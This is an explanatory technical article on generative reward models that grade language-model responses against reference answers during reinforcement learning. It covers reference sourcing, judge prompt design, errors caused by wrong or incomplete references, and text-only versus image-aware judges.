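# Generative Reward Models That Grade Against Reference Answers

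## Why some tasks need a model to do the grading

A generative reward model is a language model that grades another language model's responses, and the grade serves as a reward in training. Often the grader also receives a reference answer, a good answer that a person or a model wrote beforehand, and compares each response with it. Developers use these graders when no program can check the work, such as a chemistry result stated in ordinary sentences, a description of a photograph, or advice to someone with a health worry. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

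### How a reward changes a model

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a score for each attempt steers later attempts. The model in training is the policy, and the score is the reward. In the usual loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the policy samples several responses to a question. A grader gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the rewarded responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. For example, if the question is 17 × 6 and five of eight sampled responses end in 102, the updated policy will produce 102 slightly more often.

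Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, as the basic form of this update. For a question x with reference answer a and a sampled response y, the parameters move in the direction of the average of

r(x, a, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

over many samples. Here r is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. The reward acts as a multiplier, so a response with reward 1 gets a full push and a response with reward 0 gets none. Most current methods first subtract the average reward of the group, which pushes below-average responses down.

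The model being trained usually receives its reward once, at the end of a response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, and under an outcome-level reward every token except the last earns zero. One grade therefore has to cover hundreds of small choices, and it is the only information the model gets about what its developers wanted. A grade also cannot create an ability from nothing, because a good response has to appear among the samples before any grader can reward it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the method's success to whether the model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability before training starts.

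### Where the reward comes from

The grader that takes the least compute is a rule-based verifier, a program that checks responses by fixed rules. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known correct answer using hand-written equivalence rules and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests on the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the advantages: the score is the same every time, grading takes almost no compute, and developers can work out what they are training the model to do.

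A scalar reward model is a language model that puts out a single number. It takes in a prompt and a response, normally without a reference answer. To build one, human annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the model until the preferred response y⁺ tends to score higher than the rejected response y⁻. The standard loss, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out, is

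−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where R is the model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. This approach has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why developers go through preferences at all: nobody can write down complex human values as one reward function.

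A generative reward model, or judge, reads a prompt and generates text. In reference-based grading, the prompt contains the question, the response, the reference answer and some instructions. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge of 1.5 billion parameters that reads a question, a reference and a short answer, writes out some reasoning, and ends with true or false. The judge that Su and colleagues trained gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first, and the probability of the verdict token can serve as a reward between 0 and 1. Papers on mathematics and science often call such a judge a "model-based verifier".

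| Source of reward | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | The response, plus a correct answer or a set of tests | Usually 1 or 0 |
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and the response | One number, with no text |
| Generative reward model | The prompt, the response, instructions and often a reference answer | A verdict in text, or the probability of a verdict |

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) names three drawbacks of replacing a program with a learned grader: the grader introduces bias, the policy can't become more competent than the grader, and running a second model on every response takes extra compute. *What Broke & Why* therefore advises developers to make a task checkable by program if they can, though many tasks can't be checked that way.

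### Three kinds of task

A program can easily compare a single-number answer with the answer key, but programs vary in how accurately they do so. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit of four rule-based verifiers on correct answers rewritten in notation that provably kept their meaning. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. One also accepted answers that were off by one when the number was 10,000 or more, because the error it allowed grew with the size of the number.

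Other questions have a known answer that a fixed rule still fails to recognise. Ma and colleagues give an example from chemistry, where the task is to find the partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol above a solution of the two. The answer key reads "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The response was a full sentence that gave 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol, which the key rounds to 26.3. An exact string match would fail on both the wording and the extra digit, and the rule-based verifier marked the response wrong. A model-based verifier marked it right. The two verifiers also disagreed in this way on a physics answer of 4.9 N·m where the key had 4.9 J, an equivalent unit. In training, each such error by the rule-based verifier means that a correct answer gets no reward.

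Many exam questions are hard to grade with rules. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

Advanced mathematics causes similar trouble, because one object has many correct notations. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that SymPy, a widely used algebra library, failed to match −4ni with −4in when the two answers typeset the symbol i differently. They also collected 200 cases in which a rule-based verifier and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. Two people labelled each case, and on the 168 where both gave the same label, o3 agreed with them 94.05% of the time. Because this figure covers only disputed cases, it excludes any errors that the verifier and o3 shared.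 In the examples that *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) presents, o3 wrongly gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

Other tasks have no single right answer. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) lists three properties that many of them share: no automatic verifier of overall quality, several requirements to satisfy at once, and several valid responses to each request. Suppose the task is to describe a photograph, and the reference answer is "A brown dog is asleep on a red sofa". The response "A chestnut spaniel naps on the crimson couch" may be just as accurate, but it contains only two of the reference's nine words. "A brown dog is asleep on a red car" contains eight of them and is wrong. A third description might leave out the sofa and mention the afternoon light, and whether it is a good answer depends on what the description is for.

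Matching text against a reference is an even less reliable measure of quality for advice. Someone who asks whether to tell an employer about an illness could get two sound replies, one about legal protection and one about how to open the conversation, with hardly a sentence in common. Unlike the chemistry response, which differed from its key only in form, two good pieces of advice can differ in substance, and no list of equivalence rules would turn one into the other.

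### Reference answers and ground truth

Ground truth is an answer known to be correct, against which a grader can mark others right or wrong. A reference answer is a good answer that the judge receives for comparison, and it need not be the only good one. The reference answer for the vapour pressures is also ground truth, so anything that conflicts with 30.0 and 26.3 torr is an error. The reference answer for the photograph doesn't settle what is correct in this way, since a response can differ from it and still be right about the picture.

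A reference can also serve as ground truth without anyone having verified it. To build a training set of 248,748 problems, Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model answer each newly generated problem eight times and kept an answer as the reference if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it. Majority agreement is decent evidence of correctness, but a mistake that the model makes consistently would become the reference, and the judge would then grade other answers against it.

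Papers use terms such as "no verifiable ground truth" loosely, for both the chemistry kind of task and the advice kind. Su and colleagues say structured reference answers are typically unavailable in medicine, economics and other fields, yet every question in their data has an expert's answer that they treat as objective. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-verifiable" to mean general instruction-following, where one reference is often not enough to define a good response. Aggarwal and colleagues use "hard to verify" for mathematics and physics problems with known answers, while *DeepSeek-V4* uses it for tasks that developers traditionally handled with human feedback.

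When a task has a correct answer, a judge is supposed to recognise it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines two error rates: the share of incorrect responses that earn a reward (false positives) and the share of correct responses that do not (false negatives). Both definitions assume that each response has a true label. Su and colleagues provide some evidence that models can recognise correct answers. When two different language models marked the same responses against expert references, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the multi-subject questions. That agreement is high, though both models could still be wrong about the same response.

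They also trained policies on each type of reward. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the multi-subject test fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with a rule-based reward and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with a small judge model. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the rule only checked whether the response contained the reference string, and the model that graded the final test had also produced the verdicts used to train the judge. Even so, the decline under the rule-based reward is hard to dismiss.

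When a task has no single right answer, there is no true label, so researchers usually use human preference instead. Shi and colleagues measured how often a judge picked the same response out of two as human annotators did. Averaged over 11 open models and five datasets, agreement was 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it. Guessing would give 50%. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, report that people preferred their trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the 94.05% for o3, because they measure different things. Aggarwal and colleagues could drop the 32 cases on which their annotators disagreed, because the question had an answer and the remaining cases were clear, whereas two people can prefer different advice without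 either being mistaken.

### How the practice arose

Researchers compared machine output with references long before they used language models as judges. BLEU, from 2002, and ROUGE, from 2004, score a translation or a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written text, so they have the same problem as the dog-on-the-car example. Some researchers have since used these overlap scores directly as rewards. According to Liu and colleagues, reward models began to be used in training large language models around 2022, in the scalar form that RLHF requires.

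In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested strong models such as GPT-4 as graders for evaluating chatbot answers, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". These models were cheaper than a panel of people but had biases of their own, such as a bias towards long answers. Model grading moved from evaluation to training in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues recast reward modelling as ordinary text prediction in their work on generative verifiers, and Mahan and colleagues did related work on generative reward models.

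During 2025, researchers extended the approach beyond mathematics. Su and colleagues applied reference-based judges to medicine, law and economics in March, and Ma and colleagues covered physics, chemistry and finance in May. Other groups that year used reference answers to write rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that a judge applies to open-ended responses. By August 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) had identified rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. It also warned that developers often document these practices only in part.

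DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and had the policy itself act as the judge. Other developers combine different kinds of grader. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction-following and code, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no verifiable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference. Over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based one on science and mathematics by an average of 2.0%.

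## The reference answer and what the judge is told to do with it

The judge compares a response with a reference answer, which experts can write, a stronger model can generate, or developers can reuse from earlier training data. These options differ greatly in cost.

### Where references come from

Expert-written references take the most work. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in business and finance to write 160 difficult questions with worked answers. Each question and its answer took about an hour, and every answer went through at least two checks. Even if the answer alone took half an hour, 60,000 references would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

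Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 instructions for about 40 US dollars, or less than a tenth of a cent per reference, without any checking. Having people check the references adds some cost, but people may not need to write them. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o answers that people had verified helped judges nearly as much as answers that people had written.

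Developers often already have usable references from supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before reinforcement learning and trains a model to imitate example answers. Reusing these examples costs nothing extra, but they cover only the prompts in that dataset. A mediocre example also matters more as a reference than it did among the many thousands used in fine-tuning, because the judge compares every response to that prompt against it.

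### Instructions for using the reference

Shi and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It mainly covers pairwise grading, in which the judge chooses the better of two responses. The study tested 11 open judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five human-labelled datasets containing 1,385 pairs. Because judges tend to favour one position, each judge graded every pair in both orders, and the accuracy figures average the two passes. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the reference answers.

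The table compares six of the prompts. Its last column covers LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the worse response departs from the instruction but looks attractive, for example because of its formatting.

| Prompt | Use of a reference | All five datasets | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | None | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Ref-Free | None, but more detailed criteria | 73.7% | 67.8% |
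| LLMBar-Ref | Included, with little guidance | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| HREF-Ref | Included, with some guidance | 74.8% | 62.3% |
| RefMatch | Judge picks the more similar response | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | Judge uses it to decide which response is better | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Simply including a reference raised accuracy only slightly. With the LLMBar prompts, a reference from GPT-4o added 1.7 points, and one the judge wrote itself added 1.0. In the cleanest comparison, between RefEval and Ref-Free, which share most of their wording, the reference and the instructions about it added 5.4 points. The gain varies by dataset. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, RefEval scored 76.7% and the best prompt without a reference scored 76.5%.

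HREF-Ref, which comes from earlier work, does mention the reference. The judge should compare each response with it for accuracy, natural language and compliance with the instruction, but is also invited to choose by its own aesthetic taste, as it might between two poems.

RefEval opens by describing the reference as effective, factually correct and an example of successful instruction-following. The judge then has specific uses for it:

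- It checks the facts in each response against the reference.
- It works out how the reference manages to be helpful, accurate and natural, and considers how closely each response matches that.
- It marks down content that goes beyond what the reference contains.

The final question is still which response follows the instruction better.

The RefMatch prompt calls the reference "ground-truth". The judge first identifies which aspects of the reference are essential, given the instruction, and finally decides which response is more similar to it. Shared words or formatting do not count if a response fails a requirement. Under this rule, the caption about the dog on the red car should lose to the one about the spaniel.

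Similarity works less well as a criterion when the judge is strong. With GPT-4o as the judge and its own answers as references, Shi and colleagues measured 84.6% for RefMatch, 86.8% for Ref-Free and 87.6% for RefEval. A strong judge can apparently identify the better response even when it is less similar to the reference, but RefMatch keeps the judge from choosing it.

References also made the 11 judges more consistent with one another. Two judges picked the same response 76.6% of the time with Ref-Free and 81.4% of the time with RefEval. Their accuracy rose too, which matters because judges who follow the same reference could agree more even when it is wrong. References also improved pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one response at a time. When the researchers converted 1-to-5 scores into preferences, accuracy rose from 67.8% without a reference to 73.6% with one.

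Using several references adds little. When the judge graded each pair five times, using a reference from a different frontier model each time, and took a majority vote, accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single source of references. Putting three references into one prompt gave worse results than RefEval with one reference, but the three-reference prompts also had much less detailed instructions.

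### Why weaker judges gain most

Mistral-7B, the weakest judge in the study, went from 47.0% with the base prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, and Llama-3-8B went from 60.1% to 77.5%. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B only went from 85.2% to 85.9%. For Qwen-2.5-14B, RefEval was slightly worse than the Ref-Free prompt, at 82.4% against 83.3%.

This is probably because a judge without a reference must first work out what a good response would contain, then compare the candidates with that. Small models often fail at the first step, and a reference lets them skip it. Large models can usually produce something close to the reference themselves, so being given one helps them little.

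Krumdick and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They had six models answer questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and human annotators marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. On pairs of responses to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 with no reference and 0.92 with a human-written one. The reference helped more on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, raising agreement from 0.30 to 0.83.

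If this is right, strong judges should also improve when the reference is better than any they would write. Shi and colleagues had an expert correct 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, without seeing the responses or the human verdicts. With RefEval, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% and GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%, gains of about five or six pairs out of 319. The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence. The researchers chose the 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so changing those references could only raise GPT-4o's accuracy.

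References from a weak model do little to help a strong judge. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu-2-7B and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. (These figures are from the paper's results table. Its text gives 80.3% for the score without references, which would make Tulu's references look much more useful.) The smaller judge Qwen-2.5-7B gained about two points from Tulu's references, nearly as much as from GPT-4o's.

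### Training on the judge's choices

Shi and colleagues tested whether better judging also improves the trained model, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves. They first trained each model to imitate the 60,000 DeepSeek-V3 references. Each model then wrote five responses to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself, making 600,000 comparisons in total. The response with the best average result became the preferred response y⁺, and the one with the worst became the rejected response y⁻.

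The final stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises the average of

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β controls how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. The loss has the same shape as the one for scalar reward models, with these probability ratios in place of the scores. The judge's only influence is on which response goes in which place, so this experiment doesn't test a judge whose grade is itself the reward.

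The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. ArmoRM is a scalar reward model that replaced self-judging in one comparison run.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
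| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM as the judge | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement came before references were used in judging. For Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval, imitation added 28.9 points, self-judging without a reference added 13.6, and giving the judge the reference added another 5.6. The AlpacaEval gains from the reference are well outside the margins of error. On Arena-Hard the confidence intervals overlap, slightly for Llama and substantially for Qwen. An 8-billion-parameter model with a reference did about as well as a judge as a reward model of the same size that needed preference data to train. Choosing the pairs by similarity to the reference, using the automatic measures ROUGE and BERTScore,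 gave much smaller gains.

References from a weaker model also helped. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, self-judging with a reference beat self-judging without one by 44.4 to 42.6 on AlpacaEval and by 58.3 to 41.7 on Arena-Hard. The model's AlpacaEval score was still far below the 73.1 it had reached with DeepSeek-V3's references. The weaker references lowered the score more when the model imitated them than when it used them to judge. Before any judging, imitating them had brought the model only to 28.7.

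The benefit also depended on the task. References helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, but on creative tasks they helped Llama considerably and Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use on open-ended tasks and that Qwen had too little training after pretraining to use them there, but this is a guess based on only two models.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored the two benchmarks, so a policy can score higher without people finding it more useful. The models in the training experiment all date from 2023 and 2024. Current judges are much stronger than Llama-3-8B, and the pattern across the 11 judges suggests that they would gain less from a reference unless it contained something they could not have worked out themselves.

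### Wrong references

A wrong reference can reverse the reward. MT-Bench includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the reference, which drops a minus sign and ends with an area of 0 and the claim that the triangle does not exist. The correct area is 3. A judge that follows this reference rejects every correct response and rewards responses that repeat the error. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of the benchmark's references for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

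When judges were deliberately given wrong references, they rejected many more correct responses, though they also accepted fewer incorrect ones. A random reference from elsewhere did not have this effect. A slightly wrong reference can therefore do more damage than an irrelevant one, and sometimes more than having none.

Self-written references carry the same danger, because a judge that can't answer a question will tend to write a wrong reference for it. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with the annotators on pairs of responses fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own. All five judges did better with their own references on questions they had answered correctly, but none did on questions they had got wrong. An average over all questions can hide this failure, since a strong judge answers most of them correctly. Self-written references also made judges more lenient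 towards their own responses, which matters when one model is both judge and policy, as in Shi and colleagues' training runs.

Judges do not always follow the reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and measured how well 13 judges graded by the reference they were given. For a question about a goalkeeper, a random replacement might be an unrelated person's name, and a plausible one might be the name of a different goalkeeper. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. Its most common error with a replaced reference was to reject a response that matched that reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself would have given, so the judges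 were evidently able to compare a response with a reference.

Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before its verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more chances to use its own knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-5, the newest model in the test, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions.

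Whether a judge should overrule its reference depends on which answer is right. Lee and colleagues score a judge as correct when it follows the reference, even if the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues score it against the true answer, and they describe judges that noticed a wrong reference, overruled it and graded correctly. In training, a judge that sometimes overrules references protects the policy from some bad ones, but it also discards good ones that contradict what it learned earlier, such as when a fact has since changed. A judge as compliant as GPT-5 passes nearly every mistake in the references on to the policy, so developers who use one have more reason to check their references, particularly for plausible errors, which even the less compliant judges often followed.

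### Incomplete references

Many references are correct but leave out other acceptable answers, or give more detail than the question requires. Most of the resulting errors are rejections of correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a test of 624 answers in which judging by the reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

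The same work includes 26 answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references, which lacked the information needed to confirm these answers, gave them average scores of about 0.3. Scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 for judges given retrieved facts.

The imbalance is similar in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts, using official answers as references. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which is about 15% of the answers that people considered correct. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Whether such an answer should be rewarded depends on the question and can't be determined from the reference alone.

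Newer judges still have trouble recognising paraphrases. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 graded responses against a rubric and failed to credit 14.2% of the factual criteria that most human annotators considered met, typically because the response stated the fact in different words. A rubric criterion is not a full reference answer, but grading against either requires the judge to recognise paraphrases.

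Such errors slow training and also make valid responses less likely when their reward is below average. If the judge repeatedly rejects paraphrases and less common answers, the policy will move towards the content and phrasing of the references, including on tasks that call for variety.

### Good responses that differ from the reference

For open-ended tasks, even a correct and complete reference can mislead the judge, because a good response may include different content. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries in which people had marked the errors. A judge given the article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it was also given a correct, human-written reference summary, it wrongly flagged 70%. The reference helped it find more of the real errors (93%, up from 84%), but its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy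 on correct and faulty sentences, fell from 0.769 to 0.618, where guessing would give 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how summaries select material. A sentence can be faithful to the article but have no counterpart in the reference, and the judge then reports it as unsupported. The judge could have looked for support in the article, but they suggest that comparing two short texts may be easier than searching a long one, though they did not measure this.

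The effect reversed on questions with one correct answer. A judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the background knowledge needed to answer. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct response to such a question more or less repeats the reference. Repeat runs gave nearly the same figures for the summary result, but it comes from one dataset and one judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

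This may not conflict with Shi and colleagues, whose judges evaluated summaries better with a reference, because those judges chose the better of two whole summaries and did not search for errors. If both summaries contain material that the reference lacks, a penalty for unsupported content may affect them about equally and leave the choice unchanged. The RefEval instruction to mark down content beyond the reference also suits LLMBar-Adversarial, where many of the worse responses add things nobody asked for. It is risky for judging descriptions of a photograph, because an accurate remark about the afternoon light would count against a response if the reference had left it out.

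### Adapting the reference to the response

One way to avoid penalising a valid difference is to make a new reference for each response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, have a language model revise the response itself and then use the revision as the reference. For an instruction x, a response y and a grading criterion a, the method has two steps:

r* = R(y | x, a), then s = F(y | x, a, r*)

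Here R is the model that revises the response, r* is the revised text, and F is the judge, which gives the score s. If the response is good, the revision should change little, and the judge receives two similar texts. If the response has faults, the differences between the texts show where they are. For pairwise grading, the method revises one of the two responses, chosen at random, and uses the other as an imperfect guide.

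In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to give the right word group for "Happy, Joyful". One response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other is "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the two words are synonyms, which is true but follows a different reading of the task. With that answer as the reference, the judge criticised both responses for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first, against the human verdict. When the reference was revised to "Emotions", the judge chose the second response because the first left out "Joyful".

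The benefit was largest for stories, where good answers vary most. Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's correlation (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order) to measure how closely the order of GPT-4's scores for story endings matched the order of human scores. The correlation was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written one and 0.25 with a revised one. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge, the human references cut the correlation from 0.26 to 0.09, and the revised references restored it to 0.26. The human references told different stories from the responses, but they were not bad.

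For translation, where acceptable answers resemble one another, human references did slightly better (a correlation of 0.415) than revised ones (0.407). Across three datasets of human preferences, GPT-4 picked the preferred response 74.9% of the time without a reference, 76.4% with its own direct answer as the reference and 78.1% with a revision. Majority voting over three rounds of grading without a reference still did worse, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

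The method has a weakness on questions with a correct answer. If the revising model can't solve the problem, it may carry the response's mistake into the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found the same problem with self-written references, and it could be worse here because the revision starts from the faulty text. In reinforcement learning, every sampled response would also need its own revision, whereas a fixed reference serves the whole group. Eight responses to one prompt would get pointwise scores against eight different references, and a weak response with a modest revision could score as well as a much better one.

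## What the judge is shown: text alone or the image as well

Multimodal models take images, video or sound as well as text, and a judge can grade their responses with or without access to that material. Suppose the question is what colour a woman's laptop is, and the reference answer is "bright pink". A judge without the picture can still mark "silver" wrong, but if the response adds that the woman is sitting by a window, it can't check that claim. Developers have built both kinds of judge, and the choice affects which mistakes lower the policy's reward.

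### The inputs to a grading call

A prompt for a multimodal judge can contain up to five inputs besides the instructions.

| Input | What the judge can check with it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the response addresses it, in the right unit and detail | Equivalent answers look different |
| Reference answer | The essential claims | The judge has to work out the answer itself |
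| Final answer | The claim that the policy settles on | A guess that the policy later dropped may earn credit |
| Reasoning | Whether the steps support the answer | A lucky guess earns full reward |
| Image or video | Claims that the reference does not mention | True details and invented ones look alike |

*VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chart question that asks for the gap in percent between two scenarios, with 47 as the reference answer. The benchmark's scoring script rejected "47%" and "0.47" because it read both as 0.47 and compared that with 47. It accepted 46 because it allowed an error of 5%. A judge that reads the question can tell that "47%" and "0.47" are right and 46 is wrong.

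Some developers make this use of the question explicit. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), the judge follows a fixed procedure in words: it identifies the type of answer, extracts the content, uses the question to rewrite the reference as a complete sentence, and then compares it with the response in a way that suits the answer type. A reference of "47" would become a statement about the gap between two scenarios, which is easier to compare with a prose response.

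The final answer and the full response support different checks, so a system may grade them separately. *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes one prompt that compares the extracted answer with the reference and another that scores the whole response against separate criteria. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a large vision-language model, is the judge for both.

A judge that sees the policy's reasoning can penalise a correct answer reached by a faulty route. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) gives this as one reason for using GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model from OpenAI, to verify answers to general visual questions. A text-only judge can find gaps in the logic but not misreadings of the picture. If the policy writes "three red mugs and four blue ones, so seven" and the picture shows two red and five blue, the sum is valid and the total is right, so the judge needs the image to catch the error.

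The judge in *Grounding the Score* (2026) receives the image, the question and the reasoning so far, and estimates the probability u that the current step is correct. The reward for the step is 2u − 1, so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.

### Judges that read only text

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, to answer questions about images. Their judge, a separate language model, receives the question, the reference and Qwen's answer, all as text. If the reference is a definite answer, the prompt tells the judge to compare strictly but allow for different units. If the reference is open-ended, the prompt tells it to accept a response that reflects the information in the reference and adds no factual errors. The judge returns 1 or 0, because the researchers expected fewer misjudgements from a yes-or-no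 decision than from a graded score.

They leave out the image mainly because they found that language models judged more accurately and hallucinated less than vision-language models, though they give no figures. A judge that looks at the picture can misread it in the same way as the policy and reward the mistake. Comparing two short texts avoids that risk. But the finding dates from July 2025, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since.

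Judging from text alone also takes less compute. A 2048 × 1024 pixel photograph takes up 2,678 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, and the researchers sampled 16 responses to each question. Showing the judge such a photograph with every response would add nearly 43,000 tokens per question, unless the system processed the image once and reused the result.

Yang and colleagues found no misclassifications in a user study of 1,000 cases, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, they chose tasks that suit this judge. When they compiled their 130,000 training questions, they left out any without a unique answer, such as requests to describe an image or write an essay. The study is therefore good evidence about questions like the one on the chart, but provides little evidence about captions.

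Training on those 130,000 questions raised the model's score from 61.6 to 69.5 on MM-Vet, a test that combines several visual skills, and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, which covers mathematics with figures. On RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in everyday scenes, the score fell from 68.6 to 66.5. Because the only comparison is with the model before training, these results show that a text-only judge can provide a useful reward, but not whether a judge with access to the images would have done better.

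The developers of STEP3-VL-10B also selected questions to suit their judge. GPT-OSS-120B checked each candidate question four times, and the developers kept only those on which all four checks agreed for training. For open-ended requests, a different judge compared the response with one from a stronger model.

### What a text-only judge cannot settle

In the sleeping dog example, the reference caption is "A brown dog is asleep on a red sofa". One response correctly adds that afternoon light is falling on the sofa. Another wrongly adds that a cat is lying beside the dog. Both additions are plausible and neither conflicts with the reference, so a text-only judge has no evidence to tell which is true.

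If the judge accepts additions that don't contradict the reference, the response with the invented cat gets the same reward as the accurate one, so training doesn't discourage the invention. If it rejects everything the reference leaves out, the policy learns to omit true details. Telling the judge to penalise factual errors doesn't help much, because it can recognise an error only if the error conflicts with the reference or with general knowledge.

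Some prompts address this with an explicit rule. The text-only judge in *Vero* (2026), for example, is instructed to treat the reference "as ground truth for any visual content", while also accepting valid variations of it. This settles direct conflicts, such as the blue sofa, but the judge's verdict on the cat is still a guess.

### Judging answers about video

Video makes the problem harder because a reference of one or two sentences may represent several minutes of film. The policy in *FrameMind* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that can request more frames while it reasons, either a single frame at a given second or between 8 and 20 frames from a chosen interval. An exact-match rule grades multiple-choice and numerical answers, and GPT-4o mini grades free-form ones.

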